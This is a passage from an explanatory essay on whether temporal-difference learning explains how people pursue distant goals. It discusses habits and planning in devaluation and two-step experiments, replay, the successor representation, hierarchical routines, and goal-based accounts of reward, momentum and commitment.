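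Byrnes avoids the remaining loss by leaving discounting out of his model. Value predicts the next reward the brain will register, however far off, instead of a discounted sum of all future rewards. In his example, anyone who eats a jelly bean now will lose an arm to a monster tomorrow. People refuse the jelly bean because thinking about tomorrow makes the plan unattractive immediately. He allows that brains may discount as well. If they do not, his account needs another explanation for impatience.

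A plan for a holiday a month away must also keep its value through interruptions, since nobody thinks about a holiday continuously for a month. Suppose someone is doing algebra when an alarm reminds her of an appointment. An ordinary TD learner would use the value of the appointment to update the value of the algebra. Byrnes suggests that the brain briefly sets its learning rate to zero at such interruptions, so that a plan keeps its value until she returns to it. If discounting also pauses, only the time spent thinking about the holiday counts. Ten minutes a day for a month comes to 60,000 steps, compared with 8.64 million for the whole month. Byrnes thinks a known pause in the firing of certain striatal cells might set the learning rate to zero, but he has reasoned through his basic circuit without simulating it.

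His answer helps least when someone has never succeeded before. The thought "I'm getting lunch" has value because lunches have been good before, but "I'm becoming a surgeon" has never led to being one. The new thought may take some value from older ones that share features with it and did lead to rewards, such as winning respect or helping someone in pain, just as a first trip to Japan can benefit from earlier trips to Spain. That would explain why someone wants to start, but it does not improve the odds of any particular guess. In the task with 20 choices, a motivated learner without further information will try more often and still succeed about once in a million attempts.

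### Where lasting concepts come from

The answer also assumes that the learner already has a thought like "I'm getting lunch". A baby on the same bus may see only a series of seats, streets and strangers, with nothing connecting them to the meal. The TD rule can change the value of an existing concept, but a reward prediction error is a single number and does not specify which moments belong together. In Byrnes's account, other learning processes build concepts by finding patterns in what the person perceives and does, and the value function takes these concepts as its input.

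Gerstner and colleagues suggest two ways a brain might keep such a concept available. Continuing activity in networks of neurons could hold information across a delay, so learning would not depend entirely on traces at individual synapses. They also speculate that traces last longer in higher brain areas, where these traces could connect abstract ideas that change slowly. Neither idea covers a month, during which a person sleeps 30 times and thinks about thousands of other things. The brain would have to recall the concept each time in a form close enough to the earlier one for the same value to apply.

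This explanation risks accounting for too much, because a theorist can make a TD model reach almost any distance by adding, after the fact, a concept that lasts from the first step to the reward. The same problem arose with the time between trials in the mouse experiments, where whether TD predicted the result depended on the choice of representation. To test the claim, researchers would need to identify the concept independently, for instance by decoding it from brain activity during the wait, and then check whether people who lack it learn more slowly.

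People also learn many of their concepts from one another. A child who has never been on holiday hears the word, sees photographs and watches her parents get out a suitcase, so she can have the concept before a holiday has ever rewarded her. The concept may even have some value for her by then, because her parents sound happy when they talk about holidays.

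## What does the brain add when it plans?

A lasting thought can make a holiday attractive, but working out which flight to book takes model-based planning. Planning also helps when an outcome is far off, because someone who can foresee it doesn't have to wait for its value to spread back to her current situation one step at a time.

### Spoiling the food

Researchers use a procedure called outcome devaluation to test whether animals plan. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and then see whether the animal still works for it. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which rats learned to press a lever for a food and later received that food with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When they returned to the lever, rats with moderate training pressed less. No food came during this test, and the rats had not pressed the lever since becoming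 ill, so they could not have learned from pressing that it now led to something bad. A stored value for pressing should therefore have been as high as before. The rats must have combined their knowledge that pressing brings this food with their knowledge that the food is now bad.

Longer training can remove this sensitivity to devaluation. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives four daily sessions as an example of short training and 15 as an example of extensive training. After extensive training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, as a learner with only stored values would. Psychologists call this behaviour habitual and the flexible kind goal-directed. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after long training, whereas rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal cortex, act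 habitually even after moderate training. The two kinds of control therefore seem to depend on partly separate circuits, and either can take over when the other is damaged.

Training does not always produce habits, though. Dickinson argued that habit formation depends on whether the animal still notices that working harder brings more reward, not on the amount of training. Rats that press different levers for different foods stay goal-directed for longer. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol still pressed less after free access to it, even when they had completed at least 100 sessions.

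Habits have been even harder to create in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students. If practice had created a habit, the group with more practice should have been more likely to keep pressing the pedal that protected that wrist, but it was not. Two of the other attempts repeated a 31-person experiment, the only earlier one to have produced habits in people by overtraining.

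Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with years of driving the same way home. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may also make the opposite error and mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation is too weak. A person who still likes a snack has a good reason to keep working for it.

### Planning or looking up the answer

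Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that when a stored value and a plan favour different actions, the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain.

Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one discovery about a later step immediately changes the estimate for every action that leads there. But each further step of search adds error, since a planner usually has to ignore some of the possible paths. Looking up a stored value avoids this error, but TD learning needs many trials to make the value accurate, and the value is always somewhat out of date if the world keeps changing.

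A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these differences can produce habits. Let n be the number of rewarded trials and d the number of actions needed to get the food:

uncertainty of the stored value = 0.07 + 4/n

uncertainty of the planned value = 0.02 + 1/n + 0.04 × d

| Rewarded trials | Stored value | Plan, one action from food | Plan, two actions from food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
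| 100 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

At first, planning is more reliable than the stored value for both actions. After 100 trials the stored value becomes more reliable for the earlier action, which turns into a habit, but never for the final one. Simulations by Daw, Niv and Dayan showed the same pattern.

Rats can behave this way too. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When the rats were full, they pulled the chain much less but kept pressing the lever, even though they did not want the food. However, the evidence that actions close to the reward stay flexible is not very strong. In one of the data sets that the 2005 theory was meant to explain, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

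This theory implies that the brain should rely on stored values for long-range goals, because a search that covers years would produce enormous errors. But a first-year medical student has no experience from which to learn accurate values for the later stages of a surgeon's career. Search and stored values would both give poor estimates, even if one were less uncertain than the other.

Planning also takes time. The model in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* compares the expected benefit of planning with the reward the animal could otherwise have earned in that time. It calculates the lost reward from the average reward rate, R, which Niv and colleagues used to explain vigour. If R is 0.1 per second and planning takes two seconds, planning is worthwhile only if it should improve the outcome by more than 0.2. People seem to make a similar comparison.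 Kool, Gershman and Cushman found in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* that people relied more on habit when planning became more demanding but earned them no more reward.

### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one measurement per animal, after training. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that distinguishes planning from model-free learning on every trial, while people are still learning.

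In each trial, the participant makes two choices. The first is between options A and B. Option A leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a pink screen 30 per cent, and option B has the reverse odds. These odds never change. Each screen then offers two more options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly, so there is always something new to learn.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the pink screen, and wins. A model-free learner that gives credit to the choices before a reward becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner knows that B is the better way to reach the pink screen. If both screens were worth 0.5 before and pink is now worth 0.6, the planner calculates

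A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

and switches to B.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats the first choice | Repeats the first choice |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats it | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats it |

(These are tendencies. In practice, people also tend to repeat their last choice whatever happened.)

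Seventeen people did 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat the first choice, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The best-fitting model used a weighted average of stored and planned values, with median weights of 61 per cent for stored values and 39 per cent for planned ones. The effect of winning was clearly positive in 14 of the 17 people, the planner's pattern was clearly present in 10, and 7 showed both.

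### Did people misunderstand the game?

The mixture could also arise because people misunderstand the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free. For example, a player might believe that choosing A makes a win more likely whichever screen follows. After winning through a rare transition, this player would choose A again. The usual analysis would count that choice as model-free, even though it comes from a mistaken model.

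*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how this idea arose by accident. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had produced results that neither kind of learning could explain, which made them suspect that participants had misunderstood the instructions. They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave physical causes for what happened. In one version, a musician travels by magic carpet to play the flute for genies on two mountains. Across two such versions, 45 people made almost entirely model-based choices.

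Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023), in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, repeated the experiment and agreed that better instructions encourage planning. But they still found that a win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect grew when people could associate an option with a particular response, for example because each option stayed in the same place on the screen. Confusion therefore seems to explain some, but probably not all, of the apparent model-free influence.

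Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because in some versions of the task a purely model-free learner produces the pattern they take as evidence of planning (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*). People may also have a good world model and not use it. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, participants' mouse movements showed that they often knew which screen was coming, even though they didn't use this knowledge in their first choices. They may have had little reason to use it, since planning barely increases winnings in the original task (*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*).

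The proportions of 61 and 39 per cent are therefore weak evidence of how much people plan in general. The experiments do show that people can use knowledge of what leads to what, and that they use it more when they understand the situation. A better explanation of the task cannot improve a model-free learner's choices.

### Replay

A planner predicts consequences when it has to choose. A learner could instead update its stored values in its spare time, so that a quick lookup later gives the right answer. Sutton proposed a scheme like this for artificial agents in 1990. The agent applies the ordinary TD rule both to the steps it actually takes and to steps it remembers or generates with its world model.

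In the corridor example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a room ten steps before the reward needed 97 attempts to reach half its final value. One real attempt followed by 96 exact replays gives the same result, because the arithmetic is the same for real and remembered steps. The order of replay also matters. If the corridor is completely predictable, the learner can use a learning rate of 1. Each replay from the first room to the last then moves value back by only one room, but a single replay from last to first gives every room its full value.

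When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire one after another, each at a particular place on the track. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats stopped at the end of a run, the same cells fired again in reverse order, all within a fraction of a second. A TD learner would need this reverse order to carry value back quickly from a reward, but the timing alone does not prove that rats use replay for this purpose.

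Replay might also link events that an animal has never experienced together. In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, people and mice learned that certain sounds came before certain images, and later that some of the images led to a reward. When they heard only the sounds, they could infer which ones predicted a reward. While the mice rested, hippocampal cells that represented a sound became active together with cells that represented the reward, although the sound and the reward had never occurred together.

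This complicates the devaluation test. Suppose a rat has eaten the cheese and become ill. If it then rests and replays "turn left, find cheese" with the cheese's new value, the prediction error lowers the stored value of turning left. On its next visit, the rat avoids the left-hand corridor by looking up that stored value, though it appears to be planning. A flexible choice therefore does not show whether the brain worked out the option's new value during the choice or beforehand.

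To look for planning at the moment of choice, researchers scanned 20 people doing a version of the two-step task whose stages showed faces, tools, body parts or scenes, each of which produces recognisable brain activity. When people chose as a planner would, activity related to the upcoming images appeared as they made the decision, so at least some flexible choices involve looking ahead at the time. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* found that people's knowledge of the task's structure also changed their stored, model-free values, but only if they had received explicit instructions.

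Replay greatly reduces the number of real successes a learner needs, but it requires at least one success, real or imagined. In the task with 20 correct choices in a row, a learner that has recorded a million failures and no success can replay them any number of times without producing a positive prediction error. With a good enough world model, it could imagine a success, but the quality of the model would then limit what it learned. For example, a student who imagines surgery from watching television dramas might train herself to want a job that is unlike real surgery.

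### The successor representation

Another way to get some of the flexibility of planning is to store predictions about future situations separately from how good those situations are. The successor representation does this. For each pair of situations it stores how often the learner can expect to be in the second after starting in the first, with later visits discounted. If M is the table of these expectations and R lists the reward in each situation, then

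V = MR

which means: multiply each expected visit by the reward there, and add up the results.

In a simple example, a rat at a junction turns left to a cheese room 80 per cent of the time and right to a bran room 20 per cent of the time. Each journey ends in one of the rooms, and the discount factor γ is 1.

| Starting from | Expected visits to the junction | To the cheese room | To the bran room |
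|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheese room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bran room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose cheese is worth 1, bran 0.5 and the junction 0. The junction's value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The rat then learns, away from the maze, that cheese makes it ill, and cheese becomes worth −1. The rat can update every value immediately by changing one number in R. The cheese room's value falls to −1 and the bran room's stays at 0.5, so at the junction the rat turns right without first having to go back to the cheese room. The same arithmetic could explain why rats approached the salt lever when they became salt-deficient, if M records that the lever leads to a salty taste.

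But the junction's own value becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7. That is too low, because the rat will now turn right and get 0.5. The table describes where the rat used to go, so a rat using it to decide whether to enter the maze would wrongly stay out. The table also fails when the maze changes. If someone swaps the two corridors, the rat has to walk through them again before M is correct, whereas a planner told about the swap could use the information immediately.

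People showed this uneven flexibility in two behavioural experiments, adapting better to changes in the rewards than to changes in which event followed which. A full planner should handle both kinds of change equally well, while a simple model-free learner should handle both badly. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* assigns the successor representation to the hippocampus and model-free learning to the dorsolateral striatum, and combines them according to how reliable each has been. The combined model can reproduce the mixed choices people make in the two-step task without searching through future possibilities.

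The brain could learn the table with the TD rule. For each situation j, the learner updates

M(now, j) ← M(now, j) + α × [visit + γM(next, j) − M(now, j)]

where "visit" is 1 if the present situation is j and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the rule for value, with a visit in place of a reward, and it is an example of the generalized prediction error that some researchers think dopamine carries.

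A learner can therefore build M by exploring, before it has received any reward. If a reward later turns up somewhere it has been, all the places that lead there gain value at once. Ordinary TD learning cannot do this. But expectations about distant situations still spread back one step at a time and fade with the same discount factor. A situation that the learner has never reached also has no entry in the table, so the successor representation alone cannot give value to becoming a surgeon. And the table needs a million entries for a thousand situations, whereas ordinary TD learning needs a thousand values.

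### Treating a long course of action as one step

People planning a holiday think in steps such as "book the flight" and leave the muscle movements to routines they already have. Hierarchical learning similarly treats a whole course of action as one step with a beginning, an end and a single value.

If the routine takes k small steps and brings a total discounted reward of G along the way, the learner compares the situation at the end directly with the one at the start:

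δ = G + γ^k × V(end) − V(start)

In the corridor, value took about 2,000 attempts to move back over 200 steps. If the learner already has ten routines of 20 steps each, value has to move back over only ten routines, which takes about 97 attempts at the same learning rate.

Ready-made routines also make search easier. In the task with 20 choices, suppose the learner has eight routines, each covering five choices, and has to pick the right one four times in a row. There are then 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations instead of more than a million. But if a routine it needs is missing, no combination of the eight will succeed, and the learner would have been better off searching the million combinations.

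The formula still includes γ^k, so it discounts a reward at the end of a month-long routine as much as one at the end of a month of small steps. Discounting once per routine would avoid this, but it would imply that people are indifferent between a quick route and a slow one with the same number of routines.

Routines might also explain some habits. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine proposed in 2014 that practice joins actions into sequences that the animal evaluates only when they end, so it may continue a sequence even though the reward has lost its value. The rats that pressed the lever but then did not pull the chain do not fit this proposal well, because a rat running a single fixed sequence should have done both. In the two-step task, *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the related possibility that people choose a whole sequence in advance. Someone who repeats a winning sequence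 after a rare transition looks model-free even if she planned the sequence.

A learner also needs to know when a routine has gone well, since most stages of a long task bring no reward. Hierarchical models give the learner an extra internal reward for reaching a subgoal. In 2011 Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues looked for signs of this in people who steered a virtual truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a place that changed the truck's distance to it but not the length of the whole journey. Parts of the brain, including the anterior cingulate cortex, responded to these jumps, as if progress toward the package mattered separately from progress toward the house. But the experimenters had given people the subgoal. The hierarchy saves time once someone has useful subgoals, and it does not by itself explain how a person finds them or keeps to them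 for years.

### How many steps ahead do people look?

The number of possible futures grows quickly with each step. With two options at each step, there are 8 sequences of three steps and 256 of eight. Most laboratory tasks require people to look only two or three steps ahead, so they show that people can plan but not how far they could plan if they had to.

In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues used a deeper task. People moved among six places, with two possible moves from each. Every move won or lost a known amount, and people had to plan sequences of up to eight moves. When a sequence contained a large loss, they tended to stop evaluating it there, even when later gains would have more than made up for the loss. For example, if a move that loses 70 leads to one that wins 140, the pair is worth 70, but someone who stops at the loss doesn't discover this. This pruning can save a lot of work,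 because ruling out one of the two opening moves in an eight-move tree removes 128 of the 256 sequences. But it is a poor way to evaluate plans such as going to medical school, where the losses come before the gains.

People can also search part of the way and then use a stored value to estimate the rest. In 2016 Keramati and colleagues found evidence for this in a task with three steps. Their participants looked ahead for some distance and used learned values for what lay beyond, and they looked less far ahead under time pressure. The value of a plan in such a scheme is

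discounted rewards foreseen in the first d steps + γ^d × V(where the search stops)

This is ordinary model-free choice when d is 0 and full planning when d reaches the end of the task, so the two are ends of a scale. Drummond and Niv give the example of expert chess players, who rarely plan many moves ahead in the middle of a game and rely on their knowledge of which positions are usually good. Near the end, they work through all the relevant sequences of moves. Game-playing programs also combine search with learned evaluations.

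Practice can increase how far ahead people plan. In 2023 van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a search model to people's moves and found that stronger players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can directly count the moves a player has imagined. All these tasks also have fixed rules and a few possible moves at a time, which makes planning in them much easier than planning a career.

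### Do dopamine errors include plans?

Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned 17 people during the two-step task and found that the signal in the ventral striatum followed a mixture of model-free and model-based errors. People whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based signals. The team was testing the simplest two-system account, in which dopamine errors train the stored values and planning happens elsewhere, and had expected the signal to follow the errors of a purely model-free learner.

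That result is now in dispute. Researchers who re-examined reports of such mixtures found flaws in the analyses that had probably made the results misleading. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no evidence of model-free errors in the ventral striatum. They also found that instructions that led people to plan correctly reduced mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people fall back on stored values to save effort. Whether or not they are right, the scans offer little support for a striatal signal that comes from stored values alone, and fMRI cannot show that a signal is dopamine.

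Recordings from dopamine neurons provide more direct evidence. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* used sensory preconditioning, the tone, light and food procedure described earlier. Dopamine neurons responded to the first of the two cues, although food had never followed it. The same neurons responded in the usual way to cues that had been paired with reward. Similarly, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the newly correct target after a single unrewarded look at the old one, and one model traces dopamine ramps to inferred values.

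These findings change the inputs to the prediction error more than its form, since the formula for δ does not specify where the values come from. Suppose a rat hears the first cue without warning, γ is 1 and the value just before the cue is 0. If the cue's value comes only from past rewards, V(next) is 0 and so is the error. If the brain infers from its world model that the cue will lead to food and values the cue at 0.8, the error is 0.8. The cells receiving a dopamine burst of this size would get the same signal as from an ordinary TD error.

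Replay is a more conservative explanation. The rat might have rehearsed the two cues and the food together between sessions, which would have given the first cue an ordinary stored value before the test. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to disrupt replay during the rest periods and see whether the dopamine response to the first cue disappears.

### TD learning inside planning

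Most of these additions build on the TD rule. Replay applies it to imagined steps, the successor representation applies it to expected visits, and hierarchical learning applies it to longer steps. Limited search uses values that TD learning may have produced. The main exception is a choice simple enough to search to the end. For example, a rat choosing whether to press a lever for food two actions away needs to know only what follows what and how much it wants the food now. Learning what follows what also depends on a different error, the gap between the situation the learner expected and the one it got, which a reward prediction error cannot measure.

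TD learning is therefore more a part of planning than an alternative to it, but this weakens the theory's claims about motivation. Knowing what TD learning has given a high value is no longer enough to predict what people will pursue. We also need to know what their world model contains, how far ahead they search and which possibilities they leave out.

A better world model does not remove the need for values either. Suppose a student can correctly foresee the next three stages of her training, none of which brings any reward, and γ is 0.9 per stage. If she values the situation at the end of her search at 0.6, the plan is worth 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 0.44. If she values it at 0 because she has never been in a similar situation, the plan is worth 0. More accurate predictions of those three stages will not change that, so she has to get the value from another source.

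## How do people keep pursuing a goal that pays nothing for years?

A medical student can know every stage of a surgeon's training and still drop out in the third year, because on most evenings revising anatomy is less pleasant than doing something else. About half of all long-term efforts, such as dieting, giving up smoking or learning a foreign language, fail, according to *Plastic frontal pole cortex structure related to individual persistence for goal achievement*. Planning can identify the steps toward a goal, but something else has to keep a person working through them while the outcome is still years away.

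### Rewards that come from having a goal

The TD rule takes the reward r as given, but a brain has to produce its own. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this problem the reward paradox. Evolution can explain why food and warmth are rewarding, but not why people work so hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain.

Their answer extends the homeostatic model, which explained salt appetite by defining reward as movement toward the body's ideal state. They suggest that people also learn ideal states for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Reward is then

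reward = distance from the ideal before − distance after

Suppose someone is 3 units short of her savings goal and 4 units short of her fitness goal. If the two shortfalls combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, her distance from the ideal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of fitness reduces the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of savings reduces it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The same amount of progress brings a larger reward on the goal she is further from, which would help to keep her goals in balance.

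On this account, a student who passes an anatomy exam gets a reward that day, because she is closer to being a surgeon. The TD rule doesn't need to change, and it now has many small rewards to learn from instead of one distant one. But she has to know how far she has come. If she judges her progress by hours at her desk, she will find those hours rewarding whether or not she learns anything. Necessary detours will also feel like failures, as when a nurse gives up a good salary to start medical school. And the theory does not explain why this student's ideal is to be a surgeon while her sister's is to be a pilot.

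Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that a goal determines more than the reward. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The racer has to watch the gates and choose when to turn, while the other skier looks at people's faces and may do best to stop. In TD terms, the goal affects what counts as a state, an action and a reward.

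In one brain-imaging study, people imagined choosing objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and activity in several cortical areas reflected how useful an object was for the current goal more than what the object was. In another, people chose one of two equally distant targets and were then knocked off course, closer to the other. They usually kept heading for their original target. Runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they were aiming for, so the same finishing time can please one runner and disappoint another.

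This makes TD learning more flexible but harder to test. If a theorist can choose a goal that redefines the states, actions and rewards, the model can fit almost any behaviour, and the goal provides most of the explanation. Molinaro and Collins accept that a complete theory of learning must therefore also explain how people choose their goals.

### An abstract image as a reward

If goals create rewards, even a meaningless picture should work as a reward once someone has made it the goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* with fractals, which are intricate abstract patterns. On each trial, participants saw a new pattern, learned that it was the goal, and tried to obtain it. They learned from these patterns, and the patterns produced reward-like signals in brain regions associated with dopamine. The signals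 were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex was more active as people took in the goal.

However, people learned less well from the patterns than from points. Molinaro and Collins investigated why in a follow-up, *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, a correct answer produced a goal pattern and a wrong one a different pattern. The students also pressed a separate key to "collect" each point or goal pattern, which showed whether they had recognised it.

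| Experiment | Goal pattern | People analysed | Correct answers with points | Correct answers with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| 2 | Same throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

People learned well from both, since guessing would have given 33 per cent. Collection errors were very rare and did not predict who learned less from patterns, so failure to recognise the goal explained little of the difference. Memory load explained more, since keeping the same pattern throughout removed most of the gap, although it also gave people more chances to come to like the pattern.

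The remaining gap in learning may mean that students found the patterns less rewarding than points. They rated the patterns slightly lower (3.41 against 3.60 out of 5 in the second experiment), and in the best-fitting model a goal pattern was worth 0.94 of a point on average, though the uncertainty range, 0.69 to 1.21, includes equal value. The gap was also larger for students with lower estimated values, but this is weak support because those estimates came from the same choices that showed the gap.

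By the end of the second experiment, students liked the goal pattern better than the other one, though they had shown no preference at the start. This suggests that a goal can give an arbitrary object some lasting appeal. But a student who knows that the pattern means "correct" can also use it as information to remember the right key, without finding the pattern rewarding. The brain scans can't identify dopamine, but they make it more plausible that the patterns acted as rewards.

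In TD terms, these experiments only change which outcome counts as r = 1. The experimenters also chose the goals, and people could reach them within seconds. A goal that lasts for years would have to keep producing rewards through long periods when nobody reminds the person of it.

### Progress toward a goal

Progress toward a goal could keep a person going until they complete it. Aenugu and O'Doherty (*Building momentum*, 2025) studied this with a game in which people collected three kinds of token, showing cats, hats and cars. Seven tokens of one kind completed a set and earned 10 points, but an incomplete set earned nothing. On each round, players chose which kind to try for, and they could switch at any time without losing any tokens.

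The odds changed after each block of 30 rounds. In one type of block, the best kind of token came 80 per cent of the time when a player tried for it, and the other two came 20 per cent of the time. The best kind changed with every block, so players often found that the set they had nearly finished had become hard to complete.

Suppose a player has five cats and two hats, and the chance of getting a cat has just fallen to 20 per cent while the chance of a hat has risen to 80 per cent. The two missing cats will take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, and the five missing hats will take 5/0.8 = 6.25, so the player should switch to hats. But if the player had six cats, the last one would take only five rounds on average, and it would make sense to finish that set first.

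People persisted more than these calculations justify. When one set had the most tokens and another had the best odds, they chose the fuller set more often in every type of block. They still preferred it when Aenugu and O'Doherty counted only the rounds on which a forward-looking program, tuned to do well at the game, would have chosen another set. They also tended to return to the fuller set after leaving it, which reluctance to switch would not explain. Telling players the odds in each block, though not which token had the best odds, reduced the bias without removing it.

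Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a model in which the value of a goal is its momentum:

value = speed × progress + bias

Progress is the fraction of the set that is complete. Speed is a learned estimate of how fast the set is filling, and the bias lets an empty set have some value. The learner updates speed and bias using the error

δ = γ × value(next) − value(now)

Suppose a player has three of seven cats, so progress is 0.43. With the model's starting values of 0.5 for speed and 0.1 for bias, the set is worth 0.314. A fourth cat would raise that to 0.386. If γ is 0.95, getting the cat produces an error of 0.95 × 0.386 − 0.314 = 0.052, and getting nothing produces an error of −0.016. One success therefore outweighs three failures. Even if the chance of a cat falls to 20 per cent, with four failures for every success, the errors almost cancel, so the set loses value slowly and the player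 keeps trying to finish it.

The momentum model's prediction error has no separate term for reward. Progress encourages persistence because the model builds it into the value function, so a set becomes more valuable as it fills. Juechems and Summerfield propose a different change to TD, in which progress is itself the reward. Neither version explains why anyone wanted the goal in the first place. The momentum model predicts which of several goals a person will work on, but the experimenters supplied all three goals in this game.

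*Building momentum* reports four experiments, with 44, 49, 67 and 39 people. The momentum model fitted their choices better than the alternatives, including one that mixed forward planning with a preference for the fullest set. But several models reproduced the main pattern, so the fourth experiment used sets of four, six and eight tokens to distinguish between them. Someone who has collected two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to finish either set, but the cars are 75 per cent complete and the cats 50 per cent. Forward planning depends on the number of tokens missing, whereas the momentum model uses the fraction collected. The momentum model again fitted best, although it did not fully capture how often people avoided the middle-sized set.

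In the first experiment, the model fit 72 per cent of players better than an alternative that learns which token has the best odds and sticks with it. When players knew the odds in each block, that figure fell to 58 per cent, and the players whom the alternative fit better completed more sets.

In simulations where the odds drifted gradually, relying on momentum earned almost as much as planning and needed less computation. It did worse when the odds reversed suddenly. Long careers contain both kinds of change, so it is hard to say whether people would gain or lose by relying on momentum.

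Progress in the game is also unusually easy to see, because players could count their tokens. They completed many sets in a session of about half an hour, so they knew from experience that a full set would earn a reward. Someone five years into a research project may not know how much work is left.

### Why people stick to what they chose

People become attached to goals even before they make any progress. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, describes a study in which people chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Adults and children who learned the costs afterwards tended to keep the goal they had chosen. Neither momentum nor a wish to recover past losses can explain this, because they had not yet invested anything in the goal.

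Holton and colleagues give three reasons why such stubbornness might be useful, even if it loses points in a laboratory game. One is that it saves effort, since someone who decided in the morning to make lasagne can shop for it without comparing every possible dinner at each shelf. If the shop has no pasta sheets, she is more likely to try another shop than another recipe, which suggests that people adjust their plans while keeping the same goal.

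A goal can also protect people from temptation. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may prefer a home-cooked meal all afternoon, then prefer a takeaway when she walks past a restaurant. If her goal makes her less likely to notice the restaurant, she is less likely to change her mind.

Third, a concrete goal can motivate people when its purpose is too abstract to do so. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people may play a sport for exercise or company, but during the game they want to win. "Get the ball in the net" guides each movement far better than "be healthy". In the same way, "pass anatomy" may move a student who would get little done by thinking about a lifetime of helping patients. But she may also keep trying to pass after she has stopped wanting to be a doctor.

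Commitment could keep people on a goal by adding value to it or by making them ignore the alternatives, and the difference matters for TD. Suppose the current goal is worth 5, an alternative is worth 6, and commitment adds a bonus of 2. The person stays, because 7 is more than 6. If the bonus is fixed, a loss of 1.5 in the current goal should have the same effect as a gain of 1.5 in the alternative, because either change makes the alternative worth more. But in a study by Holton's group, people were more sensitive to a drop in the value of their current goal than to an equal rise in the value of another. They increasingly ignored the alternatives as they made progress, and the more committed people were worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

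A bonus would only change the reward, but selective attention determines which values are compared, which the TD rule does not do. The brain could combine selective attention with a simple test for giving up, such as comparing recent progress with a threshold. Holton and colleagues do not try to explain fully how people select goals. They also leave open whether people become more committed when commitment is more useful, as we should expect if commitment evolved for these reasons.

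Randall O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose a similar idea in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*. (Holton's co-author is Jill O'Reilly.) The 2014 paper distinguishes between selecting a goal and being engaged in one. People weigh costs and benefits carefully during selection. Once they are engaged, progress mainly drives them, and it can keep them going even if the goal is worthless. For instance, people may spend a long time choosing a film, but they rarely walk out of a bad one.

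O'Reilly and colleagues propose that progress toward an active goal releases dopamine and reinforces whatever produced the progress. This changes what counts as a reward. They also propose that people value the same activity differently once they have started it, which goes beyond standard TD learning. Standard TD learning would give writing an essay one value whether or not a student had started. The switch in value could explain why a student puts off an essay for days and then works on it happily for three hours. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that they start mostly from everyday observation, but they also built a computer model to show that the mechanism can work.

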